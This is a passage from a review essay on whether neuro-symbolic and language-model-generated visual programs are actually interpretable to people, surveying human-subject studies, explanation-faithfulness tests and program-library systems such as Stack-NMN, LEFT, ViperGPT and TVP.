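A model can have readable programs, correct operations and well-grounded symbols, yet still be of little use to the person reading it. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test of this with people. Researchers had often called module networks interpretable, but Hu and colleagues knew of no study that had checked.

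### Clear steps and hidden failures

Hu and colleagues' network, Stack-NMN, answers CLEVR questions in steps. At each step, a controller gives every available module a weight, runs them all, and averages the results by weight. Most of the modules are small trained networks with names such as Find and Transform. They trained one version with expert programs as examples and another with answers alone. They compared both with MAC, which also works in steps but uses the same general-purpose unit for every step, so it has no named operations.

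The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each step, they saw which words and parts of the picture the model was attending to. For Stack-NMN, they also saw the name of the module with the highest weight. In one test, which used 200 examples from each model, they also saw the model's final answer and rated how well they could understand its reasoning: clear (4), mostly clear (3), somewhat unclear (2) or unclear (1).

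In the other test, raters predicted whether the model had got the question right without seeing its final answer. Hu and colleagues chose 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from each model, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Correct answers on CLEVR (%) | Clarity (1 to 4) | Failure prediction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN with expert programs | 96.5 | 3.47 | 0.545 | 0.476 to 0.614 |
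| Stack-NMN without expert programs | 93.0 | 3.33 | 0.625 | 0.558 to 0.692 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 2.46 | 0.565 | 0.496 to 0.634 |

Raters found both versions of Stack-NMN much clearer than MAC. They found the version with expert programs clearest, but were worst at predicting when it would fail. They were right about 109 of its 200 examples, compared with 113 for MAC and 125 for the version without expert programs.

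The prediction results are too close to rank the models. All three intervals overlap, and only the one for Stack-NMN without expert programs is entirely above chance. If the two versions of Stack-NMN were equally predictable, a gap of 16 examples or more would still appear about one time in ten. Reliably detecting a true gap of this size would take about 600 examples per model. The study does show that clarity ratings are a poor substitute for testing prediction, since people rated the version with expert programs a full point clearer than MAC but did not predict it measurably better.

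Hu and colleagues suspect that this version learned to produce intuitive programs by imitating the expert ones, and that these programs may not describe how it solves the problem. This is plausible because trained modules can take over each other's functions, as Subramanian and colleagues later measured. But Hu and colleagues did not test their suspicion, and there is another possible explanation. Raters judged each model on its own mistakes. The version with expert programs makes half as many mistakes as the other, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

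Raters may have found MAC less clear than Stack-NMN partly because they had more to look at. MAC always took 12 steps, more than Stack-NMN took on average.

The programs shown to raters were also slightly simplified. They listed one module per step, although the network averages over all modules. When Hu and colleagues made the network use only the top module, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, to 90.0% without expert programs and 94.8% with them. The displayed program was therefore close to the real computation for most questions, but modules hidden from raters sometimes affected the answer.

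Even the best prediction score would be of limited practical use, because real failures are much rarer than they were in the test. Suppose a rater is right 62.5% of the time, whether the answer is correct or incorrect. Out of 1,000 answers from the version without expert programs, about 70 would be wrong. The rater would flag 44 of those, but also 349 of the 930 correct answers, so only one warning in nine would be justified.

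### Can people use rules that a machine has learned?

Other experiments have left out the neural network and tested whether people can understand symbolic rules. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) is named after a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A system meets the standard if it can teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the same data themselves. Muggleton and colleagues measure a program's comprehensibility by how accurately people can apply it to new cases after a brief look.

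Their first experiment had 78 cognitive science students, all of whom had taken a course in the logic programming language Prolog. The students studied four programs about family relationships. One of them was

p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y)

Under one line of the program, X has relation p to Y if X has relation p1 to some Z and Z has relation p1 to Y. Two more lines defined p1 as being someone's father or mother, so p means "grandparent". Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", and others saw q1 and q2, with two-letter codes in place of people's names. The second version resembles a lexicon in which someone has renamed SHINY as C17.

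Each student answered seven questions about each program and was asked to suggest a meaningful name for p:

| Meaning of p | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score (out of 7) | Mean score of students who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

"Ancestor" was the hardest, although its program is short. It is defined in terms of itself, as a parent or a parent of an ancestor. A program's length is therefore an imperfect guide to how easily people can follow it.

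Muggleton and colleagues conclude that familiar names make programs easier to understand. The link between naming p and scoring well is harder to interpret, because recognising "grandparent" may help a student answer the questions, but working through the questions may also help the student recognise it. Asking for the name first did not improve the scores.

In this experiment, names always matched their meanings, so "father" meant father. In a trained lexicon, a familiar name such as SHINY could mislead people if it picked out something other than shiny things. The experiment didn't include such names, so it can't show how large this effect would be.

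The second experiment tested Michie's standard with 43 students. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent problem as invented chemistry, and a program called Metagol learned the correct rules from examples. One group of 22 students first tried to work out the rules from the same examples. Only one succeeded, and the researchers excluded that student from the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24.

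Some of that rise could have come from practice, since these students took two similar tests. A separate group of 21 saw the rules without trying to find them first, and averaged 4.33. The two groups' scores after seeing the rules did not differ statistically significantly. Comparing 4.33 with 1.76 removes the effect of practice, and the benefit is still large.

This is good evidence that people can use learned rules they could not have found themselves. However, all the students had a background in logic, and they applied the rules to facts they were given in writing. They didn't have to decide whether a neural network would recognise an object as shiny. The results therefore support the claim that program structure can be readable, but they don't show that readers can predict a model that also has to interpret pictures.

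### When a correct explanation makes people worse

A correct rule can also leave people worse off than no rule. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people learned a game with the same underlying structure as noughts and crosses but a different layout. Players take turns to claim cells on a map of islands, and win by holding three cells on one island or three of the same resource. Participants saw a position and chose between two highlighted moves. Some also received explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that the program MIPlain had learned.

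When people then played positions they had not seen before, those given simple enough explanations did significantly better than those who learned by themselves, while those given explanations that were too complex did significantly worse.

Ai and colleagues call the range in which explanations are useful a "cognitive window". *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) restates its two limits. An explanation is harmful if learning it requires searching through more possibilities than working memory can manage. It has no benefit if following it takes as much mental effort as a solution that uses less background knowledge.

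Two programs for noughts and crosses show that one correct symbolic rule can be much easier to use than another. The earlier program, MIGO, learned to recognise a winning move by checking that the opponent has no reply that prevents the win. A person who follows this rule has to imagine every reply. MIPlain could also count pairs, meaning two marks in a line whose third square is empty. One of its rules selects a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of the two pairs, so a person can apply this rule by looking at the board once. Ai and colleagues conclude that "only a short and simple-to-execute theory can have a beneficial effect".

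G2L2's entry for "shiny" would probably fall inside the window, because it is short and requires no search. The SCAN entries are more demanding. To predict the output for "jump around right twice", a reader has to work out a sequence of 16 actions. A reader would also have to search through different ways of combining the words to discover that the wrong type for "and" makes "jump and run twice" ambiguous. Mao and colleagues discovered this, but they had designed the system.

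*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) found in an online experiment that simplifying an explanation can help. Participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti by invented rules. For each kind, they first saw two examples with an explanation, such as why a cactus grows slowly, and then classified six new examples without help.

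Four groups saw different explanations. One group of 19 saw every detail. Another group of 19 saw details with the same effect clustered together, so that "water" and "mud" became "water or mud". A group of 15 saw explanations that left out details that were the same in every example, and a group of 44 saw explanations with both changes. The paper gives the total as 99, but the groups add up to 97.

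Clustering improved accuracy over the full explanation, both alone (p = 0.009) and combined with removal (p = 0.016), although the overall effect of explanation type only just reached significance (p = 0.049). Removing details did not significantly improve accuracy. The group with both changes answered faster than the groups with full explanations (p = 0.018) and with clustering alone (p = 0.017). Saribatur and colleagues attribute the faster answers to removal, but the group with removal alone was not significantly faster than any other. That group was also the smallest, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

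People did not notice the benefit. The groups did not differ significantly in confidence or in how useful they found the explanations. As in the Stack-NMN test, people's opinions of an explanation poorly predicted how well they could use it.

Removing details can also make an explanation less accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. Every flower in the set has spiky leaves, so the simplified explanation omits that condition. A reader would then expect a smooth-leaved flower that met the other two conditions to have a scent, but under the original rule it has none. The experiment could not reveal such mistakes because the researchers removed only details that made no difference to any example in the test. Anyone who simplified a word's program this way would have to specify which inputs the simplified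 version covers.

### How often do researchers test the claim?

Three reviews help show how researchers judge interpretability, although none counts tests with users. In *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) screened 1,902 articles and conference papers and selected 59 that combined neural networks with symbolic reasoning about text. For each, they recorded whether it met five common goals, including interpretability.

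In their table, Hamilton and colleagues list 20 of the 59 studies as meeting the interpretability goal, including the paper on NS-CL, G2L2's predecessor. But they counted a goal as met if a study's own authors reported meeting it, so the figure doesn't show how many studies had evidence of interpretability. They also graded each study's quality with nine questions, such as whether the evidence supported the findings and whether the code was available. None of the questions was about whether anyone had tried to use the explanations.

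Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, used their own judgement to grade the system designs in 191 studies on whether people can read the representation that connects the neural and symbolic parts, and whether they can follow how the system reaches a decision. They rated 74 studies low, 110 medium-low and only seven higher.

These grades are much less favourable than the claims that Hamilton and colleagues recorded, but the two reviews covered different studies and addressed different questions. The grades also depend on how Zhang and Sheng interpreted each design. For example, they gave the lowest grade to a system that applies explicit rules to concepts such as colour and shape, because a neural network produces the concepts in a form that people can't inspect. The concern is reasonable, but people might still be able to predict such a system well, and only a test with people could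 show whether they can.

Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, examined 172 papers and compared seven neuro-symbolic systems with conventional neural systems on accuracy, F1 or BLEU, a score for how closely generated text matches a reference. Five of the seven scored lower than the conventional systems, including NS3D, which extends NS-CL's approach to three-dimensional scenes and scored 10.5 percentage points lower.

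Delvecchio and colleagues describe a trade-off between explainability and performance. Their best illustration is QA-NatVer, a fact-checking system that builds a proof for each claim and was 20 percentage points less accurate than its rival. But they measured only the loss in accuracy and not how much the proofs help people, so nobody can tell whether the proofs are worth losing 20 points, or help at all.

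Measures with "human" in their names may involve no people. *NEURON* (2026), a paper on a neuro-symbolic system for medical predictions, reports scores for "human-aligned" usefulness and sensemaking. A language model produces these scores by assessing whether an explanation would help users understand, anticipate or act on a prediction. Such ratings are quick to collect, but they are even less direct evidence of a clinician's understanding than the clinician's own opinion of the explanation.

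### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested the claim that matters most to users, which is that having a learned lexicon helps people predict the model's answers, find its faults or correct them.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes six sessions in which computer science graduate students looked at the concepts used by image classifiers and marked those that seemed spurious. The task resembles debugging a lexicon, but the participants were few and expert, and the models had no word programs. Marra and colleagues suggest that users could correct errors in a neuro-symbolic model's trace and then retrain the model to avoid repeating them. Correcting a lexicon entry might have a broader effect, because each entry affects every sentence that contains the word.

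*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a useful template for testing prediction. It proposes showing people a situation and an explanation, then asking which action an AI agent will take. The score depends on whether their answer matches what the agent does, so finding the explanation convincing is not enough to do well.

This test would have to be changed for G2L2, which answers about 98% of its CLEVR questions correctly. A participant could ignore the lexicon, answer each question from the picture and predict the model's answers about 98% of the time. The test would need a large share of questions that the model gets wrong, as in the study by Hu and colleagues. It would also need a group that saw only sample questions with the model's answers, to show how much the lexicon adds. Another group could read the same lexicon with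 neutral names such as C17, to show how much readers rely on the original names.

SCAN would be a good place to start, because 26 of G2L2's 100 training runs failed and could supply lexicons with real faults. Participants could look for commands the model might misread, and find and change the faulty entry. The researchers could then run the corrected model and count how many errors disappeared, which Mao and colleagues did not do.

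A test with pictures would be harder. The reinforcement learning paper also proposes training several agents with different goals and asking people to identify each agent's goal. A similar test for G2L2 could use several copies of the model in which SHINY selects different things, such as all shiny objects in one copy and only shiny cubes in another. The entry for "shiny" would be identical in every copy, so people who saw only the lexicon would have to guess which copy was which. People who also saw execution traces for well-chosen pictures might be able to tell the copies apart.

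## Does the claim hold when large language models write the programs?

Since late 2022, many researchers have replaced the lexicon with a large language model. The model reads a question and writes a program to answer it, and other networks, most of them pretrained, connect the words in the program to the picture. Researchers still claim that people can read such systems. *pySpatial* (2026), a paper on questions about three-dimensional scenes, calls its generated programs "inherently interpretable" because researchers can inspect, debug and modify them. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) describes neural module networks as opaque and its own generated programs as "transparent and verifiable".

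### How a language model replaced the lexicon

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, an early system of this kind built on GPT-3. GPT-3 is shown a few instructions paired with programs and writes a similar program for each new instruction, so the system needs no task-specific training. The programs call ready-made modules, and VisProg displays the modules' outputs as a "visual rationale".

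In *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023), a language model writes ordinary Python. Its prompt contains the question, some example programs, and a list of functions that call pretrained models for tasks such as object detection and depth estimation. *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (2024) found that ViperGPT's performance depends heavily on the examples, which people write separately for each dataset. People therefore still supply some of the knowledge that a lexicon would contain, but in the prompt.

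The closest relative of G2L2 is LEFT, the Logic-Enhanced Foundation Model, which Hsu, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *What's Left?*, built with GPT-3.5. The language model translates a question into a formula of first-order logic, and a fixed executor runs the formula. "How many shiny cubes are there?" could become

count(x, shiny(x) and cube(x))

For every concept name that GPT-3.5 uses, LEFT creates a small neural network and trains it on the answers to questions. To compute "and", the executor takes the smaller of the two scores. It then adds up the results, so it would return 1.1 for the three objects in the earlier example, as NS-CL does.

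LEFT stores part of a lexicon entry for words like "shiny" and "left". Each has its own network, which is the same in every question, and a fixed number of inputs, one for "shiny" and two for "left". But LEFT stores no program for these words, and it has no entry at all for "how many". GPT-3.5 determines what such words contribute separately for each sentence.

### One question through such a system

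For the question about shiny cubes, a system like ViperGPT might write this program:

```
def answer(image):
    cubes = image.find("cube")
    shiny = [c for c in cubes if c.verify_property("cube", "shiny")]
    return len(shiny)
```

The first line of the function gets a list of cubes from an object detector. The next line cuts out each cube and has a second vision model decide whether it is shiny. The last line counts the cubes that remain. A reader can follow some of this but not all of it:

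| Step | Open to inspection | Hidden inside a network |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the program | The code | Why the language model wrote these lines |
| Finding cubes | The box around each cube | Why the detector accepted these objects and missed others |
| Checking for shininess | Each cut-out cube, with a yes or no | What the vision model treated as shiny |
| Counting | The whole calculation | Nothing |

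The trace is easier to read than G2L2's in one respect, because each cube is either in the list or not, so many small scores can't add up to an extra cube. But a "yes" doesn't show whether the vision model's confidence was high or low.

Newer systems write code in several rounds. In *SpatialClaw* (2026), an agent writes a piece of Python, sees the result and then writes the next piece. Each reply has sections for its purpose, its reasoning, its next goal and the code, and only the code runs. The reasoning section is also generated text, so it may not give the true reason the agent wrote the code. The code can also open separate sessions with a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text). One kind of session returns coordinates, and the other answers a question in words. If a program passed the user's whole question to the second kind, its single line of code would be easy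 to read but would show none of the reasoning behind the answer.

The Vis2State system makes more of the process visible because its programs receive only a written description of the picture. In a puzzle about pushing a box, the description gives the positions of the walls, the player, the box and the flag. A reader can tell whether an error is in the description, such as a misplaced wall, or in the code, such as a rule that allows an illegal move, and can correct either one.

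In one of these puzzles, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned in words, misplaced the flag, overlooked a wall and answered "two pushes". With Vis2State, it found the right answer, four. *Vis2State* reports that the model's accuracy rose from 82.3% to 97.8% on a benchmark of 1,800 such puzzles. Most of the gain came from tools for examining the image and running code, since the same tools without a required description reached 96.9%. Requiring the description therefore didn't reduce accuracy, although the system produced 1.7 to 2.8 times as much text across the benchmarks.

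### What a stored entry provided

In G2L2, a person can look up the entry for "shiny" once and know which program the word contributes to every sentence. The ViperGPT-style program above isn't built from such entries. For the next question, the language model might write find("shiny cube"), which leaves both words to the detector, or it might write a program that asks a vision model "Is this cube shiny?" All three programs are reasonable, but they use different networks to determine what counts as shiny, so they could give different answers about the same picture. Someone who read a thousand old programs would know how the language model had handled the word so far, but would have to guess how it would handle it next.

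A program generated by a large language model can explain one answer, as an execution trace does, but there is no lexicon to read before the system is given a question. This matters most to readers who want to know what the system has learned. Faults are also harder to trace. When G2L2 learned the wrong type for "and", the fault was in a single lexicon entry. If a language model misreads "and" in some sentences, readers have no such entry to check to find out which sentences are affected.

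LEFT avoids part of this problem because its concept networks persist, but the names still come from the language model. It can call the same relation "front" in one question and "in-front-of" in another, and LEFT then trains two unrelated networks. Hsu and colleagues suggest this as one reason why MDETR, a network without programs, correctly answered 81.7% of human-written questions about CLEVR pictures, while LEFT answered 69.8%. The researchers prompt GPT-3.5 to use standard names where possible.

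In return, these systems can handle far more language. G2L2's training data excluded ambiguous words and references to earlier phrases, whereas LEFT is meant to handle an instruction that mentions a book on a shelf, adds "the blue one", and then asks for the object to the left of "it". GPT-3.5 must identify what is blue and what "it" refers to. Hsu and colleagues also used the same logical language for three-dimensional scenes, recordings of human movement and a robot that packs objects. Earlier neuro-symbolic systems needed separate operations for each. On CLEVR's own questions, LEFT scored 99.6%.

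The wider coverage also lets people check how the system interpreted an ambiguous sentence. The program encodes a single reading, so the person who wrote "the blue one" can see whether it searches for a blue book or a blue shelf. They can catch a misreading even though they can't see what caused it.

### Right answers from wrong programs

Hsu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often a language model misstates the question. They made three new tasks from CLEVR, with 100 questions each, and ran LEFT both with correct programs and with programs by GPT-3.5. The scores are the share of correct answers:

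| Task | LEFT, correct programs | LEFT, GPT-3.5's programs | VisProg | ViperGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the object that a phrase describes | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Solve a puzzle about several unknown objects | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Complete a pattern in a grid | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

At least 6, 17 and 13 of GPT-3.5's programs must have been faulty, since a correct program would have given the right answer in those cases. The true numbers could be higher, because the grid task ends by checking whether a certain object exists, and even a wrong program has a fair chance of getting that answer right.

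The comparison with VisProg and ViperGPT favours LEFT because its concept networks had trained on CLEVR pictures. On the grid task, also, only 40% of ViperGPT's programs ran, and 10% of those gave the right answer. A program that fails to run is easy to notice. LEFT detects a formula with faulty syntax and requests another, but Hsu and colleagues write that it can't recover when a formula runs but has the wrong meaning.

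Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, checked whether programs that gave right answers were themselves correct. Two people with at least three years of Python experience graded 100 programs that had correctly answered questions about photographs. They found 77 fully correct. The other 23 had some fault, including 18 that were completely wrong or irrelevant to the question.

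The paper also gives other figures. Its abstract reports that 33% of the programs behind correct answers are wrong, but its introduction reports that only 33% are right. The introduction must be mistaken, because the same sentence gives 70% of the incorrect programs as 23% of the total, which is possible only if 33% are incorrect. Probably between a quarter and a third of these programs were wrong.

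These programs came from weak models by the standards of 2026. CodeLlama-7B, which wrote the ones described in the introduction, answered only 36% of the photograph questions correctly. Newer models probably write fewer faulty programs, but a faulty program can still give the right answer when a question has few possible answers. For example, a hypothetical program for "Is the dog left of the bench?" that only checks whether the picture contains a dog and a bench would often be right.

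A person can catch this mistake by reading the code. That is an advantage over G2L2, where reading the entry for "shiny" can't show that its vector is wrong. The two graders caught 23 faulty programs that had all given correct answers, but a correct answer gives people no reason to read the code.

Panagopoulou and colleagues therefore automated part of the check. A language model describes some pictures and gives the expected answer to the question for each one, and an image generator draws them. The system runs several candidate programs on these tests and keeps the one that passes most often. For the dog and the bench, a useful drawing would show the dog on the right. The share of correct answers that came from a fully correct program rose from 77% to 86%, though human judges considered only 75% of the tests correct.

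A simpler check tests only whether a program returns the right kind of answer, such as a colour for a question about colour. In *PropTest*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write tests like this for each program's output, which raised ViperGPT's accuracy on questions about photographs by six percentage points, to 46.1%. Panagopoulou and colleagues object that these tests can't detect faulty logic that produces the right kind of answer. The program about the dog would pass, since it returns "yes" or "no".

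Code with correct logic can also fail to give the right answer, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *CobraVPS*. So a reader who finds the code correct still has to check the boxes and labels that the vision models returned.

### Programs and written reasoning

A language model can also explain an answer by writing a chain of thought, which lays out its reasoning in ordinary sentences. This is easier to read than Python, but the answer doesn't have to follow from it. When a system runs a program and returns the result unchanged, the answer comes from the code.

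*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of explanation in two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, that alternate between writing sentences and cropping the image. The questions were about small objects in large photographs. For each correct answer, Hou and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether any crop contained an object the question asked about. At least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes' correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. In the other cases, the model answered correctly after cropping only other parts of the photograph.

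Hou and colleagues think the models often guessed from cues such as the answer options. But the models also had the whole photograph, so they may have identified the object without cropping to it. Either way, the visible steps don't explain the answer. Even a good crop doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful, because the model might not use it. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that models make little use of the visual information in their written reasoning, and that this information is often insufficient for the answer or even irrelevant to it.

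Training can improve the intermediate steps. Hou and colleagues trained CodeV, a model that writes Python to work on images, by rewarding useful intermediate outputs as well as correct answers. After this training, its correct answers came with relevant image crops much more often, and its accuracy did not fall. But CodeV writes its final answer as text after the code has run, so the answer need not follow from the code.

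In many other program-writing systems, too, the final answer need not follow from the program's output. In pySpatial, the program can reconstruct a scene in three dimensions and show it from a new viewpoint. A multimodal model then receives the original images, the program's output and the question, and writes the answer. *pySpatial* calls the program inherently interpretable, but the program only supplies evidence, which the model can disregard.

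In *VisualCoding*, Liu, Jin and Li (2026) measured the effect of this last step. Their system normally returns a program's result directly, but for comparison they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the answer from that result. On 268 questions from one benchmark, Gemini turned ten right results into wrong answers and corrected four wrong ones. On 71 questions from another, it made seven right results wrong and corrected one. So for at least 5% of the first set of questions and 11% of the second, someone who read the program and its result would have been wrong about where the answer came from.

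*Vis2State* tested an earlier link, between the written description and the program's result. The researchers chose 400 puzzles that their programs had solved, 200 from each of two benchmarks. They edited each description so that a different answer became correct, then reran the same program. It gave the new correct answer in 196 cases on one benchmark and 187 on the other. When they made edits that shouldn't matter, the answer stayed correct in 200 and 197 cases. The 17 failures to give the new answer came from programs with errors that showed up only after the edit. The failure rate among all generated programs is probably higher, because the researchers tested only programs that had solved the original puzzle.

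Another approach is to turn the written reasoning itself into code. *Active Exploring like a Pigeon* (2026) translates the sentence "From view 4, object 1 is to the left of the object 0" into

obj1 in obj0.left(view=v4)

A computer can run this expression to check whether the statement is true, which is much harder to do with free text. Like the checks in *VeryTrace*, this check detects false steps but doesn't show that the model used the true ones.

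### Libraries of programs that last

Some researchers have gone back to storing programs. As with a lexicon, a person can again study an entry once and apply what they learn to every question that uses it. The systems described below store programs for procedures, types of task or visual concepts, but none has an entry for each word.

*Transductive Visual Programming* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TVP, a system that answers questions about distances and sizes in photographs, such as how many cabinets would equal the combined height of a sofa and a television. TVP starts with five basic tools, including an object detector and a depth estimator. As it solves problems, it groups similar programs, and a language model turns their common steps into a named function, such as compute_3d_ratio or find_closest_obj. Later programs can call that function.

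Wu and colleagues compared TVP with VADAR, an earlier system that invents its tools before solving any problems. Although VADAR's programs could use the invented tools, 94.2% used only the basic ones, so a person could have read every invented tool and learned almost nothing about how VADAR answered questions. In TVP, 36.3% of the programs used only invented tools.

TVP's programs also became simpler. Their median score on a standard measure of branching fell from 3 to 1, where 1 means the code has no branches. Much of the complexity has moved into the tools, so a reader has to open compute_3d_ratio to follow the calculation, but only once. When TVP later merges similar tools, the reader has to study the new version.

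The names of these tools need checking too. TVP accepts a tool if the stored programs still run after being rewritten to use it and a vision-language model rates enough of the changed results as acceptable. Nobody checks, by hand or against labelled answers, that the tool does what its name suggests. TVP scored only 33.3% overall on its main benchmark, compared with 29.9% for VADAR and 27.2% for GPT-4o without programs, so a vision-language model's rating is weak evidence that a tool is correct.

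VisualCoding, Liu and colleagues' system, stores at most one program for each type of task, such as reassembling a jigsaw or finding the route through a maze with the fewest turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a program, runs it on labelled examples and revises it until it works well enough. The system then freezes the program, along with a rule for deciding when to trust its result. If the rule rejects a result, an ordinary agent answers the question instead, so a reader also has to know whether the program or the agent produced an answer.

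The frozen programs work with other models. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 34.7% to 63.7% when GPT-5.4-mini used them. A language model also benefits more from running the programs than from reading them. On one benchmark, Gemini scored 76.3% when the system returned the programs' results directly, 73.2% when Gemini could choose whether to call them, and 69.4% when it received the same procedures as written instructions. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy in these comparisons, as Wu and colleagues mainly did, so the results don't show whether people understand the stored programs.

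The nearest thing to a program for a single concept comes from Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*. Their system sees a few pictures that show a concept and a few that don't. A vision-language model lists the objects, properties and actions it finds, and a search procedure combines them into a program that separates the two groups. For one set of pictures, the program was

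(and (exists_object (get_objects IMG) birthday cake) (exists_object (get_objects IMG) candles))

The program accepts a picture that contains both a birthday cake and candles. Unlike SHINY in G2L2, the concept is defined by smaller named parts, so readers can see some mistakes in the text. For "carrying surfboard", the system first found a program that only checked whether someone was holding something. This fitted 96% of its 20 examples, but any reader can see that it would also accept a person holding an umbrella. With 100 examples, the program also checked for walking and a surfboard. The reader still depends on the vision-language model to recognise "holding".

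Wüst and colleagues also used their programs to find and correct faults. Some programs for CLEVR-style pictures tested for red or gold, which only happened to coincide with the right answer in the examples. Removing the two colours from the list of available properties improved performance by 13.3%. Other programs rarely tested for size, which was part of the correct rules. After the researchers added functions that checked size, one model's accuracy reached 96%, compared with 73.3% in their main experiment.

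Wüst and colleagues went further than the inspection of G2L2's failed SCAN lexicons, because they corrected the faults they found by reading the programs and measured the improvement. However, they were experts working on their own system, and the dataset had only three classes. Their system also builds its programs separately for each task and doesn't keep the program for "carrying surfboard" to interpret a later sentence containing those words.
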